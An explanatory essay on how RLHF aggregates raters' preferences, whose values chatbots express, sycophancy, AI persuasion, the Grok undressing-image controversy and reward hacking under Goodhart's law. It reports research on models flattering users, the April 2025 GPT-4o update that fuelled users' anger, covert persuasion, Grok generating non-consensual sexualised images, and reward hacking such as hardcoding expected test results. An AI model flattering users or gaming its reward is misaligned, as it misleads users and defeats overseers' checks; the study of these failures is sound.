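A beats each rival by 60 to 40, but preference training ranks B first because B has the highest Borda score. B's fitted reward is about 0.31 higher than A's. By the formula, 58% of people would therefore choose B over A, but only 40% of these raters do.

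B wins because no rater ranks it last, while 40% rank A last. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the Borda count tends to select a broadly acceptable answer over one with a narrower majority behind it. Given the same rankings, some people would call this a fair compromise, while others would complain that the method overruled a majority or that it leads to bland answers.

Small changes in procedure can reverse the result. Developers often reduce each comparison to its majority verdict before they fit the reward model. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which counts the contests an answer wins, so A wins with two to B's one. Dropping C from the list also makes A the winner, by 60 to 40, even though no rater ranked C first. A also wins if C stays and the list contains four near-identical wordings of A. If raters are evenly split between those wordings, each scores 2.7 and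 B scores 2.6. A language model usually writes the answers, so the number of wordings may depend on what that model tends to produce and not on anyone's preferences.

A comparison also doesn't record how much the choice matters to the rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for students from low-income families. If reading about it leaves each of these users, who make up 80% of the total, one unit worse off and each of the other 20% 50 units better off, including the information raises the average benefit by 9.2 units. But raters vote against it by 80 to 20, and training makes the chatbot mention it less.

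A better algorithm cannot fully fix this, because the same paper proves that a method that uses only comparisons cannot always rank answers by their average benefit, however many comparisons it gets. The ranking learned from comparisons does match the ranking by average benefit in some cases, roughly when people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every answer. It is also not obvious that strong feelings should always count for more, since that could give control to a small group with extreme views.

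The paper also tested what happens when raters apply different standards. In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, half of the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness. Reward models trained on these comparisons scored pairs of answers to "jailbreaks", requests designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of cases, the model trained on harmlessness in 3.7%, and the model trained on both in 25.1%. A method that estimated the spread of opinion about each answer, and judged the answer by the low end of that spread, cut the figure for the model trained on both to 13.4%. It picked the more helpful answer 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary method.

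### The incentive to misreport

Raters who understand the Borda count can help their favorite answer win by lying about how they rank the others. In the example with three answers, the raters who like A best prefer B to C. If some of them, 25 of every 100 raters overall, pretend to prefer C to B, B's share against C drops from 1.0 to 0.75. B's total falls to 1.15, and A wins with 1.2.

Other voting rules share this weakness with the Borda count. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule always produces one winner and at least three options can win, voters can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences, unless a single person decides the outcome. A paid rater who judges isolated pairs of answers has little reason to lie and cannot see how others voted. But if a developer trains on its users' feedback, an organised group of users might have both a reason to lie and enough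 members to affect the result.

### Where real training departs from the theorem

The Borda theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer. A real reward model computes all its scores with the same set of weights, so fitting one comparison affects the others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that fitting other comparisons can make the model score one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. The way developers collect judgements matters too. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a finding by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does follow majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison.

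The pretrained model has a kind of vote as well. Developers usually penalise the main model for moving far from its starting point, and under ideal conditions the trained model's probabilities follow the rule

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β is the strength of the training. Suppose the starting model gave answer A twice as often as B, and B's reward is 0.31 higher. With β at 1, the trained model still gives A more often, by about three to two. With β at 5, it gives B more than twice as often as A. Whether the raters' ranking or the old text prevails depends on a number that the developer sets.

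### Proposals for other rules

Majority preferences can also be circular. If a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. No set of scores can represent this, because scores always rank answers in a single order. Instead of scoring answers, *Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) looks for a mixture of answers that, on average, no other mixture beats in direct comparisons. In the circular case, this mixture gives each answer a third of the time, and in the earlier example it always gives A.

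Halpern and colleagues report that, in the worst case, NLHF sacrifices about as little average benefit as any method can with one comparison from each rater. But *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) identifies faults in NLHF. When the penalty for leaving the starting model is weak, an answer can become less likely because some raters moved it up their rankings. The result can also depend on the order in which developers train on two batches of comparisons.

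*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the main model on comparisons without a separate reward model, has neither fault, but adding a rater who ranks an answer first can make the model less likely to give that answer. Holliday and colleagues demonstrated such failures with real comparisons collected by OpenAI and with probabilities from openly available base models. They also checked their mathematical results by computer.

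One method keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but gives an answer less weight when many similar answers surround it, so that paraphrases no longer add influence. This requires someone to define similarity. Other researchers don't try to find a single winner. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes population-proportional alignment, under which a group's influence on the model's answers would match its share of the population. Developers could also train several reward models that disagree in the way people do, and show users a range of answers or let them pick the one that suits them. To learn the mix of opinion in a population, developers need more than one comparison from each rater, though two are enough under some assumptions.

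### Whose opinions current models express

In early studies, models tuned with RLHF gave answers closest to those of liberal, well-educated people with high incomes, according to *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026). *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that five older GPT models expressed values most like those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, whatever culture the prompt specified. It also cites evidence that training after pretraining plays a decisive part in the worldview a model expresses.

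The largest recent comparison suggests that models may not match the values of any country. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the results with about 95,000 people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs about matters such as religion, work and politics. People and models were placed on the same ten scales. By the paper's measure, the two most different countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from even the nearest country. The models also clustered together, mostly near a type of person who values stimulation, power and independence. About a tenth of the survey's respondents are of this type.

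The strongest part of the evidence is that about 92% of the gap came from a difference in average position. Zhang and colleagues also found that 11 of 21 representative models varied less in their answers than the people of any country, but one person answering the same survey many times would probably also vary less than a whole country.

Models are often better at predicting people's opinions than at matching them in their own answers. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, gave four models 101 questions from the same survey, for 13 combinations of country and language. They measured the gap between a model's answer and the population's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. When the prompt didn't mention a country, the average gap was between 0.31 and 0.37. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because the study took one answer per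 question and a single answer cannot match a divided population.

The changes between prompts are more informative. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 how a person from the country would answer, its gap fell from 0.343 to 0.270. When they only told it that the user came from that country, the gap barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap fell much less when it was asked to predict, from 0.312 to 0.293. The predictions improved most on subjects like religion and gender roles, and much less on democracy and trust in institutions. So a model can contain information about many groups' opinions that its default answers leave out. This is what one would expect when a model is pretrained on many people's writing and then trained towards one preferred style.

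Role-play does not reliably restore the variety. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answer as a varied set of invented Americans. On three of five questions, 97 to 100% of these characters gave the same answer, unlike real respondents to Pew Research Center surveys. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, none of six models got the direction of the difference right more than 51 times. The paper ran the Pew comparison at temperature zero, which hides minority answers, so the setting may explain some of the uniformity. But *Population Fidelity* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier research, in which models came close to a population's average answers but lost much of the variation. The groups that models favoured changed arbitrarily between models and topics.

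Developers' aims show up most clearly in politics. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) compared Swedish parties' positions with roughly 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 issues before the Swedish election. Five models usually landed near the middle, but Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. Bastiaan Bruinsma, one of the researchers, said that most of the companies seem to aim for neutral and inoffensive texts, whereas Musk has said he wants Grok to be closer to his own outlook. A middle position is not necessarily a typical Swede's opinion, since a model that argues both sides of every issue will also end up there.

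Governments may also influence which values a model expresses. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) covers a study that found major models are likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders. Censored training text or developers' caution could produce that pattern.

### From an aggregate to human values

An aggregate of human input can express human values when people largely agree. If nearly everyone prefers one answer to another, the Borda count, majority voting and most other rules will rank the preferred answer higher, and a moderate change in the sample will make little difference. This is probably why chatbots readily condemn murder. It also explains much of the appeal of the claim that AI systems reflect human values, since people who try a chatbot mostly see it agree with things almost everyone accepts.

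The inference fails when people disagree. In the circular case, every rater has a consistent opinion, but the group has no ranking for a model to reflect. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions: it follows unanimous preferences, it ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, and it lets no single person dictate the result. Every rule therefore lacks something that many people would want. Whether any such aggregate would be the right moral target is a further question.

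One could still defend the reflection claim by saying that the output then expresses the values of the developers, who chose the rule. That fits Grok's politics fairly well but fits the Borda count badly. Developers adopted the Bradley–Terry formula because it was a convenient way to fit scores to comparisons, and they had used it for years before anyone proved how it handles conflicting values in RLHF. A model trained this way may give B over the objection of most of its raters, even though no developer decided that compromise matters more than majority support.

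## Whether an AI system returns its users' own knowledge and desires

Even if a model's default answers match no population's values, each user might get answers that reflect their own values, because the answers depend on what that user types. This is the user thesis, which consists of two claims: a system tells its users only what they already know, and it gives them what they want.

The claim that AI systems return their users' own knowledge is false for much everyday use. Someone who asks a chatbot to translate a letter from Polish usually can't read Polish, so a correct translation tells them something new. The claim is more plausible when users already have an opinion. A man who thinks his sister owes him an apology might describe their quarrel to a chatbot and be told that he is right, as he already believed.

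### How training on approval produces sycophancy

Such an answer may be *sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. But the sister may really have behaved badly, in which case agreeing with the user wouldn't be sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, where a model endorses a claim it should have corrected, qualified or resisted.

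Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training on human approval can increase sycophancy. Suppose a user states a false belief, the starting model agrees with it 20% of the time, and agreeing answers all score half a point more than correcting ones. RLHF multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(β × reward), so training raises agreement to 29% when β is 1 and to 65% when β is 4. If correcting answers score higher, the same training makes agreement rarer. If the starting model almost never agrees, training barely changes how often it does, because the probability being multiplied is so small.

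Average scores can be misleading here. Suppose instead that the starting model agrees half the time and every correcting answer scores 0. Of the agreeing answers, 90% score −1, and the other 10% are unusually charming and score 3. Agreeing answers score worse on average, and light training, with β at 0.1, makes agreement slightly rarer. But with β at 1, agreement rises to 70%, because stronger training gives much more weight to the few charming answers.

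Shapira and his co-authors also tested publicly available reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong belief, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and reduced it on the others. So optimising for approval doesn't always produce flattery, and on most of these questions, answers that corrected the user scored higher on average.

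How much raters reward answers that agree with the user depends on who the raters are and what developers ask them to do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model grade how agreeable the answers were in three collections of human comparisons. In Anthropic's collection, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In Community Alignment, which gathered judgements from five countries to study differing values, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

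Developers also use language models as judges in place of human raters, and well-meant instructions to these judges can encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided awkward corrections, even of factual errors. The researchers then selected 20 values likely to encourage sycophancy and trained a small model on rules that either promoted or suppressed each one. After ten training steps, the two sets of models differed by 0.3 percentage points in how often they agreed inappropriately. After 1,000 steps, the rate was 39.9% when the rules promoted the values and 36.9% when they suppressed them. Values picked at random had effects in both directions, so the experiment shows that such rules can cause sycophancy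 but not how often they do.

Training on human approval can't be the whole explanation, because base models, which haven't had that training, also defer to claims in their prompts. Yao, Parihar and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to 13 openly available models at different stages of training (*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, 2026). They inserted a claim such as "I think the answer is B" and measured how far it shifted the model's probabilities. Base models already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. They probably learned this from human writing, since people generally trust professors more.

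Later training added a different weakness. When a user replied only that the answer didn't seem right, base models mostly kept it, but every model with later training abandoned correct answers more often than its own base model did. If the user also named another answer, most of these models gave up firmly held answers almost as often as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance, because someone weighing evidence would give up a firm belief less readily. The later training included both imitating sample answers and learning from preferences, and either could have contributed.

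### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-known case of sycophancy. On 24 April 2025 the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about a day.

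The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its usual tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

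A thumbs-up is a reaction, and the update seems to have given people more of what they reacted well to. This supports the user thesis if "desires" means reactions, but counts against it if "desires" means values, since a person who wants to stop losing their temper does not, on reflection, want a chatbot to fuel their anger. The answers also changed twice because OpenAI changed the model, while users were asking for much the same things before the update, during it and after its withdrawal.

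### What a model learns about its user

A system can follow an individual only if it has some information about that person. Many chatbots now keep a memory of earlier conversations, and this often makes them more sycophantic. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, asking it an average of 90 questions each. The researchers then gave several models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, with and without information from those conversations. Other Reddit users had judged each poster to be in the wrong, and an answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

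When the models had no information about the student, their sycophancy rates ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT 4.1 Mini. A short profile based on the student's conversations raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 for Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1. Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic after reading conversations unrelated to the student, so not all of the increase came from following the student.

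Jain and colleagues also asked two of the models to explain political topics, and had the students rate how closely the explanations matched their own views. Giving the models access to a student's conversations made no overall difference to these ratings. The explanations moved towards the student's politics only when the model could guess those politics. GPT 4.1 Mini guessed at least somewhat accurately for 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%.

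A larger test found the same tendency but a smaller average effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw inappropriate agreement, each from an invented user, and sent them to 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, while a profile of a different user made little difference. All 14 models became more sycophantic, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Without a profile, models agreed inappropriately in 34% of cases where the user seemed closed to disagreement and in 14% of cases where the user seemed open to it.

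These results support a limited version of the user thesis. Models tend to repeat a user's beliefs back, especially when they have a description of the user or the user seems unwilling to hear disagreement. But even without a description, the 14 models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% on the same messages. This large range means that how developers build a model largely determines how far it defers to its users.

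### Whether sycophantic advice leaves people where they started

If a sycophantic system only returned people's own opinions, its advice should make them more confident in what they already meant to do and move people who disagreed with each other further apart. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with 1,510 Americans and 30 decisions, such as how much money to invest in shares or give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided at once, while others talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes before deciding.

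The chatbot was sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet its advice brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations (a common measure of how widely answers vary). Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people apart. Another version, instructed to make users feel confident in their leaning, brought them less close together but did not push them further apart than having no conversation.

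Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the chatbot and allowed for its bias. People's answers to questions with a correct solution became more accurate, and their choices moved closer together when the chatbot stated more facts. More than a third of the considerations it raised went against the user's leaning, and a system that only repeated the user's views would have raised none of those. So even a system that slants its answers towards users can tell them things they did not know or had not considered.

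The participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. This seems to conflict with the favourable user tests of the GPT-4o update, though people may like a little flattery but dislike a lot. Across 102 other models, there was no trend towards more sycophancy over time. The decisions in the experiment were short and mostly economic. Someone who discusses a grievance with the same chatbot every night for months may be less able to allow for its bias than the participants were.

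### How often Claude expressed its users' values

The evidence on sycophancy is mostly about beliefs. For values, the largest study of real conversations is *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), in which Anthropic researchers studied how people used the company's Claude models in early 2025. To protect users' privacy, other copies of Claude read the conversations and reported only summaries. These copies first set aside conversations mainly about facts. In the rest, they listed the values the user had stated and those Claude had expressed, using labels of one to four words such as "efficiency" or "healthy boundaries". They also judged whether Claude had supported, reframed or resisted the user's values.

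Huang and colleagues used a separate sample of 641,900 conversations, from 27 February to 6 March 2025, to measure mirroring. They counted a value as mirrored if the same label appeared on both sides of a conversation.

| Claude's response to the user's values | Share with mirrored values |
|---|---|
| Support | 20.1% |
| Reframing | 15.3% |
| Mild resistance | 9.2% |
| Strong resistance | 1.2% |

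Claude usually didn't express the user's values even when it supported them, but this doesn't by itself refute the user thesis. The measure misses close matches. If a user asked for "accuracy" and Claude showed "precision", the labels differed and the exchange didn't count as a match. Claude can also support a value without expressing it. A person who values family bonds and wants help planning a reunion may be best served by thoroughness.

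Other features of the method push the figures up. Claude expressed some values regardless of what the user valued. When users said that they valued professionalism, Claude expressed it in 69% of cases, but it did so in about 23% of conversations anyway. The copies of Claude also listed values that Claude had only implied, but listed users' values only if they were stated outright. On average, they listed about four values per conversation for Claude and about one and a half for the user, which created more chances for a match.

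The figure for strong resistance is very low partly because the category includes only conversations in which Claude refused a request or promoted opposing values. Using Claude to judge Claude may have introduced further bias, though human reviewers who checked 80 conversations agreed with the labels for users' values in 94% of cases and for the type of response in 90%. The analysis also couldn't show what users valued but didn't mention.

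The stronger evidence against the user thesis is that Claude strongly resisted the user in 3% of the conversations in the main sample, typically when people sought harmful or explicit material. Some of them appealed to creative freedom, and Claude cited ethical boundaries in response. A system that only followed the individual user would not have refused. The thesis is still roughly right about most conversations, because Claude supported the user's values far more often than it resisted them.

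### Persuasion

A system that only returned people's own views could not argue them out of those views. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with human persuaders in experiments on almost 7,000 people. In the first experiment, British participants rated a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The models moved opinion 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, and 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did, four of whom were world champions. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to a model ended up supporting it, compared with between 24% and 34% of those who talked to a human persuader.

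The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they can supply. They wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it no longer outperformed debaters who had received extra coaching. In another of the experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to the charity Save the Children.

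The user thesis fails for both knowledge and desires in these conversations. The models gave people information that they hadn't had, or hadn't been thinking about, and changed what those people supported. The researchers chose the direction of the change by telling the models what to argue for. Information can help people find out what they would want on reflection, as a defender of the thesis might reply, but these participants heard one side of the argument from an advocate. The same method could presumably have moved many of them the other way.

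The participants had also agreed to the conversation as part of a study. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried to find out what would happen in ordinary use. They built a chatbot with web search and other common features, and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they secretly told one group's chatbot to argue against each user's opinion of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The chatbot was told to argue briefly, and only when the subject fit naturally into the conversation. A second group used an ordinary chatbot throughout. A third group also used an ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

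Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader scale of opinion, the covert effect was just detectable, at about a tenth the size of the open one. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, so some of it may have faded.

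The covert version had little effect largely because it rarely had a chance to argue. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged economic conversations, 40% of its users never saw a mention of basic income. This finding is the best support for the user thesis in the research on persuasion, because it suggests that people choose what to talk about, and a chatbot that keeps changing the subject risks driving them away.

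However, choosing the subject does not give users control over what the system says about it. In a related test, the researchers paid the same people to discuss social media and told some of their chatbots to present it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. A developer with an interest in a subject that users raise every day, such as which products to buy, would have far more opportunities to influence them than one who wanted to promote a basic income. Neither study was designed to test how such influence might change what people value over many years.

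### Elon Musk's defence of Grok

The user thesis can also serve as a defence against blame. Around the start of January 2026, users of the social network X replied to photographs of women and asked xAI's chatbot Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok often posted the altered pictures publicly from its own X account, and some appeared to show minors. On 14 January Elon Musk, who controls both X and xAI, wrote that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. He added that Grok generates images only when users request them and refuses to produce anything illegal.

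Regulators looked at the companies as well as the users. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. On 12 January the British communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into whether X had met its legal duty to protect people from illegal content. California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI two days later, and the European Commission opened one into X on 26 January.

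Meanwhile, on 9 January, X had limited the Grok account's image generation to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that it had stopped the account from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards still obtained some sexualised pictures, including of people who they said had not consented.

This sequence provides a simple test of the user thesis. Suppose someone asked Grok on 5 January to put a stranger in a bikini, and made the same request on 20 January. If Grok produced a picture the first time and refused the second, the difference came from the companies' changes, because the user wanted the same thing both times. With the system unchanged, a person who asked for a picture of a lighthouse would have got a lighthouse. The output depends on both the request and the system, and Musk's statement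 mentioned only the request.

Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, so someone with access to those instructions had added content that users did not request.

Arguments about the pictures often treat who caused them, who permitted them and who is responsible for them as one question. The users caused them by asking, and the companies helped to cause them by building and running a system that would comply. Permission was up to the companies, which decided what kinds of request Grok would carry out. But permitting something does not always make a company responsible for it. Few people blame a telephone company for carrying threatening calls, because it can't listen to every call and shouldn't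 try. Responsibility also depends on what each party intended, what it knew or should have known, and how easily it could have prevented the harm.

Musk's defence is strongest as an argument about responsibility. The user chose the woman in the photograph, had reason to know that she hadn't agreed, and wanted the result. Nobody at xAI made a decision about her. The same edit would be harmless if she had asked for it herself, and the system often can't detect whether she did. People don't usually blame a camera maker for what a voyeur photographs, and if toolmakers were held responsible for every misuse, they would block many lawful and useful uses. X had also warned that users who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

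All of this is a good reason to hold the users responsible, but it does not clear the companies. One party's responsibility doesn't reduce another's, just as a getaway driver's guilt does not reduce the robber's. The comparison with a camera is also weak, because a voyeur has to take the photograph himself, whereas Grok's users typed a sentence and Grok made and published the picture. By the second week of January the companies knew that Grok was doing this on a large scale, and they then showed that they could restrict it. How much blame they deserve for not acting earlier depends on what they knew at the time and what the law required of them.

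Musk's own statement also undermines the user thesis, since a system that refuses illegal requests does not simply do what its users ask. Following users more closely would not have prevented the harm either, because Grok's users were asking it to ignore the wishes of the women in the photographs.

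## Reward specification and optimisation pressure

The amplifier claim is that a system built from human input keeps its direction as it gains power. This is consistent with Grok giving its users what they asked for, even though some asked for bad things. Training gives a system its direction through a reward, so the claim is true only if pushing the reward higher keeps producing more of what people value.

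A reward is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Developers may want true and useful answers, but nobody can measure truth and usefulness directly across millions of answers, so training raises a score that a computer can calculate. The score may be a prediction of raters' choices, another model's evaluation or the result of an automatic test. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes all three as compression, because answers that differ in ways people care about can get the same score. For example, a program that solves a problem may pass the same tests as one with the expected results typed into it.

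When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. This is known as *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives the example of a university department that judges its research by counting publications. The count may encourage good work at first. Later, staff publish many variations of the same paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

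*Optimisation pressure* is how hard a process searches for options that score highly on a given measure. A system that writes n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one applies more pressure as n grows. In RLHF, pressure grows with β, the strength of the training. Researchers often measure optimisation pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. Picking the best of n answers gives a divergence of about ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand. A more capable system also applies more pressure, because it can find high-scoring options that a weaker one would miss.

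### Selection on a noisy score

A proxy can remain useful under more optimisation pressure. Suppose each option's score is the sum of its value and an error, which are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Since value and error have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, their expected shares of any score s are equal. An option that scores s therefore has an expected value of s/2, so expected value rises with the score.

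The score has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. So the best-scoring of 1,000 options has an average score of 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.58 and an average value of 2.29. Someone who could see the values directly would get 3.24, so the error removes almost a third of the gain. Selection still helps, and stronger selection helps more. The best-scoring of a million options has an average score of 6.88 and an average value of 3.44.

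In this case the amplifier claim is right, although on average half of a high score is luck. But the conclusion depends on the shape of the error distribution. Under a normal distribution, very large errors almost never occur. Under a *heavy-tailed* distribution they are still rare but much more common, as with earthquake damage, where a few disasters account for much of the total. Suppose the error still has mean 0 and variance 1, but its probability density at x is proportional to 1/(1 + x²)². About one option in 5,000 then has an error above 10, while a normally distributed value above 10 practically never occurs. A very high score is therefore almost certainly the result of a large error. When s is large, an option that scores s has an expected value of about 4/s, so the expected value falls as the score rises.

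| Number of options | Top score, normal error | Expected value | Typical top score, heavy-tailed error | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 7 | 0.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 67 | 0.06 |

With the heavy-tailed error, searching a thousand times as many options removes nearly all the gain. The search does no harm on average, because the expected value falls only towards 0, the same as for a random pick. The gain would also survive if value itself were heavy-tailed enough. The two kinds of error are hard to distinguish in small tests, because the difference lies in options too rare to appear in them.

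### Attributes missing from the proxy

Raising the proxy can cause harm when it uses up something people also care about. A school might have ten hours a week to divide between exam practice, a, and all its other activities, b, so that a + b = 10. Its true utility is √a + √b, so each extra hour of either is worth less than the one before. But the school judges itself by exam practice alone.

| Exam practice (the proxy) | Other activities | True utility |
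|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The proxy and the true utility rise together up to five hours of practice, so a study of schools in that range would find that the proxy works. Beyond five hours, each additional hour lowers the true utility, and the last hour lowers it the most. The school has the same aim throughout, but pursuing it means choosing ten hours of practice over five, even though five is better for the pupils.

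Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that something like this happens in general. They describe the world by a list of attributes that people care about, and assume that:

- more of any attribute is better, other things being equal;
- limited resources constrain the attributes, and raising any of them uses some of those resources up;
- each attribute has a lowest possible level;
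- the proxy includes some attributes but not all, and rises whenever one of the included attributes does;
- the system keeps raising the proxy until it settles in a state where the proxy can go no higher.

Under these assumptions, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the system would not have settled yet, because it could lower that attribute a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

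The minimum may be harmless, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out when the result is bad. They showed that optimisation drives true utility below any given level if two further conditions hold. One is *compactness*, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable. The other is that at least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall low enough. In their example, a content feed has to balance advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these they put in the proxy, total utility rose at first and eventually fell below its starting level.

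Neth accepts the first theorem but objects to the compactness condition. With that condition, the theorem applies only to worlds in which things can get bad enough, which leaves out the school, because its other activities can't fall below zero hours. The condition also excludes every utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, though proxies plainly fail in such cases too. Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some missing attribute is above its minimum today and that every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today's.

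The school meets this condition if it starts with one hour of exam practice and nine of other activities, since no timetable without other activities has a utility above 3.16. If it instead starts with two hours of each and leaves six unused, its utility is 2.83, and maximising exam practice raises it. The argument against maximising a proxy is therefore strongest where people already look after the attributes missing from the proxy fairly well and have few unused resources. The argument also applies only to the end state of the process and does not establish when harm begins.

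A trained model may give weight to qualities its reward doesn't measure, since it has also learned from human writing. Wang and Huang (2026) allow for this in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. In their model, a system divides limited effort between several qualities of its work, and its evaluators measure only some of them. Evaluation drives the system's behaviour to an extent λ, between 0 and 1. The system gives a measured quality a weight of λ × (reward weight) + (1 − λ) × (true weight), and an unmeasured one only (1 − λ) × (true weight). They proved that the system puts too little effort into the unmeasured qualities, and that the result is worse than the best possible.

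In the school example, with λ at one half and every weight equal to 1, the system gives exam practice eight hours and everything else two. True utility is 4.24, a little below the best possible 4.47 and far above the 3.16 from pursuing the proxy alone. With 100 hours, the system gives exam practice 80 and everything else 20, so both get more time. Wang and Huang describe reward hacking as inevitable under their assumptions, but their main theorem compares the outcome with an ideal one, so each increase in capability could still make people better off.

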